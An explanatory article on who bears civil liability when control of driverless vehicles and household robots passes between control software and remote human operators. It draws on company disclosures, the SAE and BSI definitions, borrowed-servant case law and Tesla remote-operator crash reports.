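# Legal responsibility for harm when control passes between AI and a remote human operator

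## How do software and remote people share control of a machine?

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots and the first household robots run on their own software most of the time. When the software cannot handle a situation, a person in an office, sometimes on another continent, advises it or takes the controls, and then the software carries on. Such a machine is a hybrid system, in which control passes between the software and a remote person during a task. The control software, which engineers also call the policy, is the program, usually a trained model, that decides the machine's movements when no person does. A remote operator is anyone who influences the machine from a distance, whether by driving it or only advising it. A handover is a transfer of control between software and person, in either direction.

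Civil liability law, which deals with compensation rather than punishment, determines who pays when such a machine hurts somebody. Most of the relevant rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are older than these machines. Judges and legislators made them with two situations in mind, a worker who causes harm on the job and a product that is defective when it leaves the factory. A hybrid system has elements of both because it combines a human operator with a manufactured product.

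Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already uses this arrangement on a large scale. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), in February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles, gave more than 400,000 rides a week, and had around 70 remote operators on duty at any one time. That is one operator for about every 43 cars, too few for each car to have someone watching it the way a driving instructor would.

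### One stuck car, step by step

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026 he asked seven companies how their remote operators work, and all of them replied. The companies were May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora, whose reply is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

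In a typical episode described in Motional's reply, a robotaxi reaches a passenger pickup area with unusual traffic controls. The control software recognizes the problem, stops the car safely and sends a request to a center in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. A remote operator there, who can see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage by the outer lane. The software checks the surroundings again at the moment of moving. If an object is in the path, the car stays put, whatever the operator suggested. Otherwise, the software drives the maneuver and continues the trip. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays parked and Motional may send somebody in person.

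Waymo's software can ask a remote operator for help without first stopping the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an exchange made up mostly of questions and answers. The software might ask which lane an unusual row of cones closes, and it keeps making driving decisions while it waits for a reply. The operator can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Waymo told a senator that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. It also pointed to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the operator proposes merging back onto the road, and the car does so.

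Remote operators of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin may advise the car, change its path or destination, or send it a short "nudge" forward or backward. If nothing else works, an operator may take direct control for a limited time. According to Tesla's letter, the operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and only if the control software grants access, and the car can go no faster than 10 mph while the person drives. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a slightly stricter rule, that direct input begins only when the car is stationary. After an accident, a lawyer would want to know which rule the software enforces. Tesla says the arrangement lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

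Sometimes control passes from a company's software to a public employee in the vehicle, with the company's staff helping remotely. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into the front seat of a Waymo car after about 30 seconds. The officer, in contact with Waymo, took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving, then drove the car to a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes.

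### Advice, supervision and driving

Engineers classify these arrangements using J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. Its definitions depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when its software encounters a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The software still performs the entire driving task. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant may also supply a new path around roadworks or give the software revised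 goals. *J3016* treats dispatching, which includes choosing the destination and departure time, as a separate job even when one person does both jobs.

Remote driving means that a distant person performs all or part of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the software on how the vehicle moves. The EU-funded project FAME adopted the definition almost word for word in *Remote driving* (2025).

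Constant supervision falls between advising and driving, with a person watching the machine the whole time and ready to step in. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, reports in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that some companies use remote staff this way, as continuously attentive safety drivers with steering wheels in front of them. The standards disagree on whether such a person is a remote driver. Under J3016, someone who waits to take over from the more automated kinds of system becomes a remote driver on actually taking over. The British vocabulary from BSI (2023), the UK's national standards body, counts a person as a remote driver merely for monitoring the road from beyond line of sight with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. BSI adapted this definition from one by the Law Commission, which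 advises the government on law reform. So an operator who watches, sees the danger and does nothing could be a driver under the British wording but not under the American one.

The companies classify nearly all their remote work as "assistance", a term they helped define. Interiano wrote that Aurora "led the charge" for clear definitions in an industry consortium. The resulting document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. In 2025 Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its program, including whether the work met the definition of assistance rather than driving, and Waymo reported that its practices conformed. None of this is improper, and engineers need shared terms. But J3016 itself warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have a different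 meaning in law, and a court is free to look at what the person actually did.

Koopman thinks the line between remote driving and remote assistance is in the wrong place. A remote assistant may have to decide whether a shape on the road is a person or a trick of the light, whether to enter the opposing lane to get past an obstruction, or whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. Koopman argues that these are driving decisions no matter who steers, and that the line should depend on whether the operator's decision can hurt somebody. Calling them advice lets the company treat the human as having no safety role, while the computer that officially has that role cannot be held to account.

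All seven companies told the senator, in one form or another, that their control software will not carry out a dangerous suggestion from a remote operator. This veto can prevent some errors. If an operator proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the sensors can detect the cyclist. The veto helps much less when the operator is wrong about the thing the software could not work out. A car that needs a human to judge whether an officer's gesture means stop or go has no reliable way to check the reply. Waymo says its software also sends requests when it could confidently proceed alone, and the veto is more useful in those cases. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an operator's wrong information.

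### What the companies disclosed

The letters show that seven firms in the same line of work have divided it differently.

| Company | What remote operators may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania, as Aurora employees |
| May Mobility | Approve the software's proposals or suggest a choice | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Las Vegas |
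| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Centers in the United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto, as Tesla employees |
| Waymo | Advise and propose paths; a few may prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Several centers in the United States |

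Waymo says it has never used remote driving, yet it has built a tool with which a specially trained operator could prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder. Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training. It is hard to say whether the tool counts as remote driving or remote assistance under J3016, since the operator starts the movement but does not steer freely. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Waymo denied in its letter that its operators monitor cars at all. The difference could matter to a claimant, because it is easier to blame someone for missing a danger if watching was part of the job.

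Unlike the other companies, Waymo also has about half its remote operators in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them along with Waymo's own supervisors. Only operators in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as collisions and dealings with the police. The overseas staff hold Philippine driver's licenses, and Waymo trains them in the local road rules of the places where its cars run. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, calls the overseas staffing an unprecedented safety risk and argues that no foreign license can replace an American one. Markey is a critic who wants regulation, and the report does not show that the Philippine operators make more mistakes than the American ones. For liability, the vendors matter more than the licenses because they put a second business between Waymo and the operator.

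The report's claim about secrecy is better supported, because the letters show that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote operators step in. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the numbers potentially misleading, and Waymo called them immaterial and confidential. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but did not say how many interactions there are. The senator's staff also found no federal standards for this work, and found that response delays differed between companies. The industry has kept writing its own guidance, most recently SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

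Someone injured by one of these cars will depend on records held by the likely defendants, which may be the only way to find out whether a person or a program chose the movement that caused the harm. Aurora ties each recorded session to the operator's individual user ID, and Waymo says it logs every interaction. May Mobility logs each suggestion and records operators' screens during their shifts, but after a session ends it does not keep the raw data the vehicle streamed to the operator.

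### The same thing in a living room

Software and remote people also share control of household robots. 1X's *NEO* is a 66-pound humanoid that, according to its maker, can lift 154 pounds. It works autonomously by default, but for a chore it does not know, such as laundry, the owner can schedule a session with a company employee, whom 1X calls an Expert. 1X describes the Expert as guiding the robot or remotely supervising it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says more plainly that people in virtual-reality headsets teleoperate the machine. Under J3016, that would be equivalent to remote driving, though the standard covers only road vehicles.

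The owner of 1X's NEO household robot can pilot it too, from anywhere in the world, using a phone app and a headset. The software, a 1X employee and the owner might each control it in a single afternoon. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reported that 1X planned to start deliveries by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch. A buyer might therefore not know whether the software or a person is likely to be controlling the robot during a given chore. After an accident in a home, there is also no traffic code to apply and usually no police report.

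### Who can be sued, and on what grounds

An injured person could try to hold six kinds of party responsible. The software developer wrote and trained the control software, and the manufacturer built the machine. The fleet operator runs the service and decides where and when the machines go out. The remote operator gave advice or controlled the machine, and a staffing vendor may employ that operator. The owner may be a company or a private person with a household robot.

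One firm can fill several of these roles. Tesla builds its cars, writes the software, runs the Austin service and employs the operators, so a claimant there has little need to work out which department was at fault. Nuro offers its driving system to carmakers and mobility companies, so the developer, manufacturer and fleet operator can be three separate businesses, each with a reason to blame the others.

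Negligence is the most general ground for a claim. A party is negligent if it owed others a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused harm as a result. The careless person might be an operator who approved a path without looking at it, or a manager who put that operator on shift after two days of training.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that someone else committed, even if it did nothing wrong itself. An employer is liable only if the worker committed a wrong in connection with the job. This matters in practice because a call-center worker can rarely pay for a serious injury, while the employer or its insurer often can.

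Under strict liability, the victim must prove the harm, its cause and anything else the particular rule requires, but not that the defendant was careless. The defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that it took every reasonable precaution.

Product liability is a manufacturer's or seller's liability for harm caused by a product defect. Special product liability rules in the EU and the UK impose strict liability. American courts also use the term "strict liability", but their tests for claims about a product's design or warnings can come close to negligence.

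Under joint and several liability, each party liable for the same harm owes the victim the whole sum and must recover the others' shares from them. If one of them is bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the others bear the loss instead of the victim. Many American states have limited the rule, and there a defendant may owe only its own share.

### Why control is a hard thing to ask about

Most of these grounds involve control. Vicarious liability has traditionally depended on the right to control, meaning the legal power to direct how a worker does the job, whether or not anyone uses it. Courts judge negligence by what a careful person would have done in the defendant's position, which depends on what that person could do. A product claim also becomes harder if a human changed what the machine did just before the accident.

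In Motional's pickup area, the software stops the car, a remote operator chooses the route, and the software drives it while watching for obstacles. In Tesla's last-resort maneuver, the software must give the remote operator access before the operator can steer. If a collision happened a few seconds earlier or later in the same trip, a different person or program would be in control. Courts have much less experience with a driver who picks the path and leaves the steering to a program than with one person replacing another in the driver's seat.

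"Control" can refer to a remote operator's control over a machine or a business's control over the operator, and vicarious liability depends mainly on the latter. When a worker in the Philippines answers a question from a car in Phoenix, Waymo's position is that its software controls the car. That does not settle whether Waymo or the vendor controls the worker, a much older kind of question for which courts have a doctrine.

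## When a worker is lent out, which employer answers for the harm?

Businesses sometimes send their own workers to do a job for somebody else. A dock authority may rent out a crane with its driver, a trucking firm may hire out a van and driver by the hour, and a vendor may supply remote operators to a robotaxi company. If the worker carelessly hurts a stranger, the stranger will usually want to sue an employer as well as the worker. Lawyers call the rules for choosing between the two employers the borrowed-servant doctrine. The lending employer is the business that hired the worker, and the borrowing employer is the business the worker has gone to serve. Older judgments call them the general and special employer, or the general and special "master".

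Judges built the doctrine mostly from accidents on docks, railroads and delivery routes. For a long time they usually assumed that a worker could have only one master at the moment of the accident, so only one business could be liable for the worker's carelessness. Someone who sued the wrong business could prove that the worker had been careless and still collect nothing from it.

### The right to control

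The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes Restatements, which set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Courts often cite them but do not have to follow them. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an employer is vicariously liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers work the employer assigned and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct in which the employee has no intention of serving the employer at all.

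Under the same section, a worker counts as an employee if the business directs the "manner and means" of the job, or is entitled to direct them even if it never does. A homeowner who hires a roofing company can choose the color of the shingles and the date of the job, but only the company has the right to tell the roofers how to tie their safety ropes. If a roofer drops a hammer on a passerby, the company is vicariously liable, even if the boss never visits the site. The homeowner normally is not, because the company is an independent contractor.

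Few jobs come with a clear statement of who may dictate the manner and means of the work, so courts infer it. Section 220 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) lists clues, including how much skill the job takes, who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts, and whether the pay is by time or by the job.

The test fits some modern work badly; a hospital, for example, cannot tell its surgeons how to cut. In its 2012 judgment on the Catholic Child Welfare Society, the UK Supreme Court thought it unrealistic to require a right to direct how an employee does the job, and said that control now means the power to direct what the employee does. That definition makes sense for telling employees from contractors, but it is much less help with a lent worker, because the borrowing employer nearly always directs what the worker does.

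A business that hires a contractor can also be liable for its own carelessness if it keeps control over part of the job, even when the worker was never its employee. Under § 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), it must use the control it kept with reasonable care. This rule applies only if the contractor has lost some of its freedom to do the work in its own way, so a general power to stop the work, inspect it or make suggestions is not enough. California's Supreme Court applied a strict version in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). A crane operator had pulled in the crane's stabilizing legs to let traffic past, then swung the boom and died when the crane tipped over. The state could have closed the overpass to traffic, but the court found for the state because the state's use of the control it had kept did not affirmatively contribute to the death.

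### A winch, a van, a mail car and a crane

The leading American case on lent workers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909). A longshoreman was loading cases of oil in the hold of the ship *Susquehanna* when a load came down unexpectedly and hit him. He worked for a stevedore, a contractor who loads ships. The stevedore's men did everything except the hoisting, for which the stevedore paid Standard Oil $1.50 a thousand. Standard Oil owned the steam winch, which stood on its dock about fifty feet from the hatch, and one of its employees ran it.

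The winchman could not tell from his position when to raise or lower a load, so he relied on a whistle blown by the stevedore's gangman on deck. The accident happened because he lowered a load before the whistle. Standard Oil argued that because the winchman worked to the stevedore's signals, he was the stevedore's servant at the time. Had the Court agreed, the longshoreman would have lost his case against Standard Oil. He would also have had trouble suing the stevedore, because under the fellow-servant rule of the time, an employer was generally not liable to one worker for another's carelessness.

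The Court ruled for the longshoreman. Justice Moody distinguished two kinds of agreement that can look alike. One business may supply workers and put them under another's exclusive control, in which case the borrower is their master for that job. Or it may agree to do a piece of work itself, through its own people. Standard Oil had made the second kind of agreement, to do the hoisting. Moody wrote that the gangman's whistle gave information rather than orders, and that obeying it showed "cooperation rather than subordination", since different crews on one large job have to coordinate to avoid chaos.

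Moody had to explain away an English case, *Murray v. Currie* (1870), in which a ship's winchman had also injured one of a stevedore's men. The shipowner had lent the stevedore the winch and some sailors, and deducted the sailors' wages from the price of the job. The stevedore chose and directed the sailors' work, so the winchman had become the stevedore's servant and the shipowner was not liable.

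The van case, *Charles v. Barrett* (1922), is almost as influential in American courts. A trucker named Steinhauser supplied the Adams Express Company with a motor van and chauffeur for $2 an hour. The express company loaded and sealed the van, then unsealed it at the railroad terminal. In between, the chauffeur was alone with it, and on one trip he struck and killed the plaintiff's son. Nobody disputed that he had been negligent. The trial judge held the express company liable, but an intermediate court dismissed the claim and the New York Court of Appeals affirmed the dismissal.

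Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that the express company told the driver where to go and when. But Steinhauser would have been liable if the driver had broken the seals and stolen the cargo, and Cardozo saw no reason to treat careless driving differently. Steinhauser had entrusted the van to the driver, who still owed him a duty to drive carefully. Cardozo then stated a rule that courts still quote: while a lent worker is furthering the lending employer's business, a court will infer a new employer only if the lender has surrendered command, and will draw "no inference of its surrender from the mere fact of its division" between the two employers.

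Ten years later, a lender did avoid liability in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Denton v. Yazoo & Mississippi Valley Railroad Co* (1932). Hunter, a porter whom a railroad hired and paid, was loading mail into a mail car when he allegedly injured a postal clerk through carelessness. A jury found against Hunter and two railroads. But federal law required the railroads only to furnish men for the loading, and postal regulations put those men "under the direction of" a government transfer clerk. The injured clerk argued that "direction" meant merely pointing out where the mail should go, as in the *Anderson* case. The Court held that the men had a duty to obey the transfer clerk, whose directions had "the force of a command", so Hunter was doing the government's work and the railroads were not liable. The injured clerk was left with a judgment against Hunter alone, and Congress did not open the federal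 government to ordinary negligence suits until 1946.

The leading British case is the House of Lords' *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (Liverpool), Ltd* (1947). A firm of stevedores hired a mobile crane and its driver from the Harbour Board, and the driver carelessly injured a man checking cargo for another company. The Board's conditions of hire stated that its crane drivers "shall be the servants of the applicants" (the customers). But the Board paid the driver, and only the Board could dismiss him. The stevedores directed what the crane did, but had no power to tell the driver how to work it.

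The Board lost in all three courts despite its printed conditions. The businesses could agree between themselves who would ultimately bear the cost, but their agreement could not make the driver someone else's servant for the purposes of a claim by an injured man who had never signed it.

### Four ways to decide

Judges in these cases use the same vocabulary and often cite each other, which hides the fact that they were applying several tests.

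The Law Lords in the crane case concentrated on the careless act and on whose job it was to prevent it. To be liable, the borrower must have had, in Lord Uthwatt's words, "authority to control the manner of execution of the act in question". Whether it used that authority on the day is irrelevant. The Court of Appeal applied this test in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure Ltd & Ors* (2006), and the borrower lost. A security firm, ASE, supplied doormen to Luminar's nightclub in Southend. One of them punched a man who was standing outside and wanted no trouble. The man fell, fractured his skull and suffered permanent brain damage.

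ASE hired and paid the doorman, and the contract stated that he was not Luminar's employee. But Luminar's manager decided where the doormen stood and made the final decision on whom they admitted. Luminar's own code of conduct limited the force they could use. They wore Luminar's uniform, and this doorman had worked at the club for two years. The judges reasoned that, unlike the crane driver, he had no special skill that Luminar had to leave to ASE. His main training was a council course of about a day and a half, with an hour or two on restraint. The judges upheld the trial judge's finding that Luminar alone was vicariously liable.

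Setting what the borrower could order beside what the worker did wrong accounts for most of the results.

| Case | What the borrower could order | What the worker did wrong | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Murray* | The whole unloading job | Ran the winch carelessly | Borrower |
| *Anderson* | When to hoist and lower, by whistle | Lowered a load before the whistle | Lender |
| *Charles* | Where to drive and when | Drove carelessly | Lender |
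| *Denton* | The loading itself | Loaded mail carelessly | Borrower |
| *Mersey Docks* | Which operation to perform, but not how to work the crane | Drove the crane carelessly | Lender |
| *Hawley* | Where to stand, whom to admit, how much force to use | Punched a bystander | Borrower |

The winch row does not fit. The winchman mistimed the lowering, and timing was the one thing the stevedore's gangman decided. On a strict reading of the test, the stevedore therefore controlled the act that went wrong. The Court avoided that result by classifying the whistle as information, but the label may not explain much, because a whistle that a man must wait for before lowering a heavy load toward people below is close to an order. The better reason for the decision is that the stevedore could tell the winchman when it was safe to lower the load but had no authority over him if he ignored the signal.

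Moody's basic question in *Anderson* was whose work the winchman was performing, and he treated control as the usual way to find out. Wages and the power to dismiss were only evidence, more or less useful. But a lent worker usually serves two businesses at once. Steinhauser rented out vans with drivers and the express company moved parcels, so a single trip across town was both companies' business. In *Denton* the answer was clear because a regulation specified who had to do the loading. Private contracts are seldom that clear on the point, and a company that expects to be sued can word its contract to suit itself.

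Under Cardozo's rule, the lending employer is presumed to stay liable, and the American Law Institute put almost the same rule into its comments on § 227 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency. In Britain the lender must prove that responsibility moved, which the Law Lords called a heavy burden. The presumption is reasonable because the lender chose the worker and can train or dismiss them. Lord Simonds added that responsibility should rest with the master in whose conduct there is some fault, even a remote one. The UK Supreme Court later described the crane-case test as so strict that a transfer became "almost impossible in practice", and suspected that the Law Lords had meant it to be. A transfer is still possible, as *Hawley* shows.

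The presumption settles cases where the evidence of control is mixed, but it has not made the results uniform. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Wagner v Motor Truck Renting Corp*, decided the same year as Cardozo's opinion, one judge said that the authorities were "somewhat in conflict" and that the court had recently tried to harmonize them with the new rule. Trial judges also had trouble with the Supreme Court's rule. In *Sonnemann v. Philadelphia, Baltimore, & Washington Railroad*, a shipper fastened freight to a boom and signaled to a hoisting engineer who worked for another business, nearly the same situation as with the *Susquehanna*. The trial judge thought that the engineer had become the shipper's servant, but the appeals court pointed out that *Anderson* governed the question.

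**The multi-factor list.** The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, uses a list of questions that it drew up in the Fifth Circuit's *Ruiz v. Shell Oil Company* (1969):

1. Who had control over the worker and the work, beyond suggesting details or cooperating?
2. Whose work was it?
3. Was there an agreement or understanding between the two employers?
4. Did the worker acquiesce in the new situation?
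5. Did the original employer end its relationship with the worker?
6. Who supplied the tools and the place of work?
7. Did the new work last a considerable time?
8. Who could discharge the worker?
9. Who had to pay the worker?

The list covers most of what the other tests look at but doesn't set how much each answer counts. In Fifth Circuit (1993) the judges wrote that no question is decisive, though the court had often treated control as the central one. In Fifth Circuit (2004) the court added a tenth question, about who selected the worker, and called four of the ten the most essential. Control was not among the four, so the court's decisions differ on which question matters most. The court still uses the list, and in Fifth Circuit (2023) applied it to a dispute over whether one company's worker had become another's borrowed servant.

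It also developed for a different kind of lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit explained in 2009 that the doctrine began as a way to make a borrower pay for a borrowed worker's negligence. Since *Ruiz*, the court has also used it to protect borrowers when the borrowed worker is the one injured. Under the federal compensation law for longshore and harbor workers, an injured worker receives fixed benefits from the employer and in return cannot sue it for negligence. The borrower in such a case therefore argues that it was the employer, which the borrower in a case like the van accident would deny.

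That history matters when someone uses the list in a stranger's lawsuit. Before a court takes away a worker's right to sue, it is fair to ask whether the worker accepted the new situation, but that question has little to do with a pedestrian whom the worker ran over. The British test has a similar leftover, since the Law Lords also said that a transfer needs the worker's consent.

### Making both employers pay

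The rule that a worker can have only one master at a time looks odd when two businesses plainly shared the supervision, and the American Law Institute did not adopt it. Under § 226 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a person may serve two masters in the same act if serving one "does not involve abandonment of the service to the other". Under § 227, a lent worker may become the borrower's servant for some acts and not for others. A crane driver, for example, might be the stevedore's servant when helping to tie up a load and the crane owner's servant when pulling the levers, so only one employer answers for each mistake. Dual vicarious liability, where both employers answer for the same mistake, depends on § 226.

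American states disagree on whether both employers can be liable. California's Supreme Court accepted in *Marsh v. Tilley Steel Co.* (1980) that they can be if they share control of the worker. Wisconsin's rejected dual liability in *DePratt v. Sergio* (1981) and kept its rule that only one of the two is liable. In its comments on § 7.07, the American Law Institute now treats whether the lender, the borrower or both had the right to control the worker as a question of fact, and favors placing liability on the employer that was better able to prevent the injury.

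The English Court of Appeal accepted dual liability in 2005 in a case about a flooded factory, reported in the Estates Gazette's *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*. A contractor installing air conditioning passed the ductwork to a subcontractor, which took on fitters and their assistants from a labor-supply firm. An assistant named Strang went to fetch some fittings and crawled back through a section of duct, which moved and broke a sprinkler pipe. Two men were supervising him, a fitter from the labor-supply firm and, above that fitter, a self-employed man engaged by the subcontractor. The trial judge had held only the labor-supply firm liable, because nothing in the contracts suggested that Strang had changed employers.

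The two appeal judges found that English courts had assumed for about 180 years that only one employer could be vicariously liable, though no binding decision required it. They held both firms liable for Strang's act, but for different reasons. Lord Justice May kept the control test and asked who had been entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop Strang from crawling through the duct. He concluded that both firms had been, but expected that to be rare. Lord Justice Rix doubted that control should be the only test. He asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that fairness required both to answer for the harm.

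Rix gave examples, which *Hawley* quotes at length. If a crane driver works his own employer's crane for a few days, using his own judgment, his employer probably remains solely responsible for him. If an agency selects a laborer and sends him to another firm's site, where he uses that firm's equipment and follows its directions, the agency and the firm should probably both answer. If a worker goes on a long secondment and fills a role in the borrower's organization, the borrower probably answers alone. The examples show that the length and depth of the arrangement matter, as well as the orders given on the day.

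The owner of the flooded factory could recover from either firm, and a British statute of 1978 governed how the firms then divided the loss. The court split it equally. May thought an equal split was close to a logical necessity, because vicarious liability does not depend on blame and so there was no blame to compare. Rix also chose equal shares, but assumed that neither firm had contributed to the loss through its own conduct or that of its other employees. If one of them had, for instance by sending an untrained man, the shares could differ.

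The nightclub case shows how differently a loss can be divided when only one employer is vicariously liable. Luminar asked the court to make ASE liable as well, and the judges refused because control had effectively passed to Luminar. Luminar then asked for a contribution on the ground that ASE had failed to check the doorman, who had been using a forged or borrowed identification badge. For this purpose the court treated Luminar as if it were the doorman. It gave ASE's poor vetting no weight when compared with punching a stranger in the face, and left ASE's contribution at nil. Luminar did have a contractual promise that ASE would cover all such losses, but by then ASE was in liquidation and its only asset was an insurance policy that the insurers were disputing.

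### The British test since 2012

In the 2012 case, about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order at a school, the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach to May's. The school's managers, not the order, employed the teachers, and the managers were already liable. The Court held the order liable too, because its relationship with the teachers was "akin to that between an employer and an employee". It saw no reason to use the strict crane-case test to decide whether two defendants were both liable, and told judges to look at the worker's relationship with each defendant separately. It also remarked that the facts of *Hawley* might have supported a finding against both companies.

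Two later decisions limited this kind of liability. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the bank had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and many of them alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The doctor was self-employed. He had other patients and clients, earned a fee for each report and could refuse work. The Supreme Court held that he was in business on his own account and that the bank was not vicariously liable, even though the examinations benefited it.

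In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the Court set out the current two-stage test. First, the relationship must be one of employment or akin to employment. Judges decide whether it is akin to employment by considering factors such as how far the defendant controlled the work, how integral the work was to the organization and who could appoint or remove the person. Second, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the person was authorized to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of that role. The congregation was not liable for an elder's rape of a woman in his own home, because his relationship with the congregation was akin to employment but the rape was not closely enough connected with his role.

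Neither case involved a lent worker, and neither overruled *Mersey Docks*. When a worker is lent out, the first stage is easy to satisfy against the lender, which has an employment contract with the worker, so the argument will be about whether it is also satisfied against the borrower. An agency doorman who spends two years in a club's uniform, taking orders from its manager, looks akin to an employee of the club. A crane driver who arrives with the crane on Monday and leaves on Wednesday looks much less like one. If the agency supplies self-employed people who really are in business for themselves, *Barclays* may also protect the agency.

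## Who answers for the remote operator's mistake?

A company that employs its own remote drivers has little basis for disputing responsibility when one of them hits something. Responsibility is harder to assign if a vendor employs the operator, and harder still if the operator never controlled the car and only responded to a query from its software.

### An employee at the controls

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For most of a year, Tesla was the only one to withhold every written account as confidential business information. It released 17 of them in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes each. A remote operator was driving in two of the crashes.

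In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of an Austin street and did not continue. The safety monitor, an attendant who rode in the car, asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over drove straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had a passenger. Tesla later told Senator Markey that it limits direct control by remote operators to 10 mph, which would not have prevented either collision.

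The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. According to Tesla's account, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports two more crashes since, both in August 2026, which hurt no one. In Dallas, an operator trying to free a car from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

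In two of these five reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field for who was driving, as Motorhead (2026) pointed out in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. In all five, Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged. Someone who read only the coded fields, and not the written accounts, could have missed the human drivers and blamed the software for the fence and barricade crashes.

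Vicarious liability is straightforward in these cases because Tesla has already conceded most of the facts it depends on. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its own employees do this work and that they cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns them. Team leads test them before they start, audit their sessions and take them off duty for coaching. Tesla therefore controls the manner and means of the work, and moving a stuck car is part of the job it gave them, so it is liable for harm caused by an operator's carelessness.

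The only thing left to prove is that the operator was careless. That should be easy with the fence and the barricade, since a driver sitting in the car would have no good explanation for hitting either. The stump is less clear. Tesla called it "hidden", which could support a defense, because nobody has to avoid what a careful person could not have seen. The claimant could reply that a careful person who can see only through cameras might not drive onto the grass. If the video froze or lagged, the operator may have done nothing wrong, and Tesla would then have no employee's wrong to answer for. The claimant would have to blame the product or Tesla's own decisions, such as letting people drive over that connection.

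Texas law gives an employer some reason to admit that a driver was its employee on the job. Since 2021, an employer that does so in a suit over a commercial vehicle can usually keep evidence of its own hiring and training out of the first phase of the trial. Tesla might rather pay for one operator's mistake than have a jury examine the whole program.

### Why nobody can work out an error rate

Crash reports leave out takeovers that went well, so Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision doesn't show how risky takeovers are. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the five crashes could come from a few dozen takeovers or many thousands. Remote drivers were involved in about one in nine of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted up to September 2026, but that share doesn't measure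 the risk of a takeover either.

Even with the missing number, a comparison with ordinary driving would be misleading. According to Tesla, in four of the five crashes the car had already stopped or was unable to proceed when the operator took over, so the operators start in the alleys and dead ends where the software fails. Motorhead also found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is expected, because both companies say they do not use remote driving, and it doesn't show how often their advisers give bad advice.

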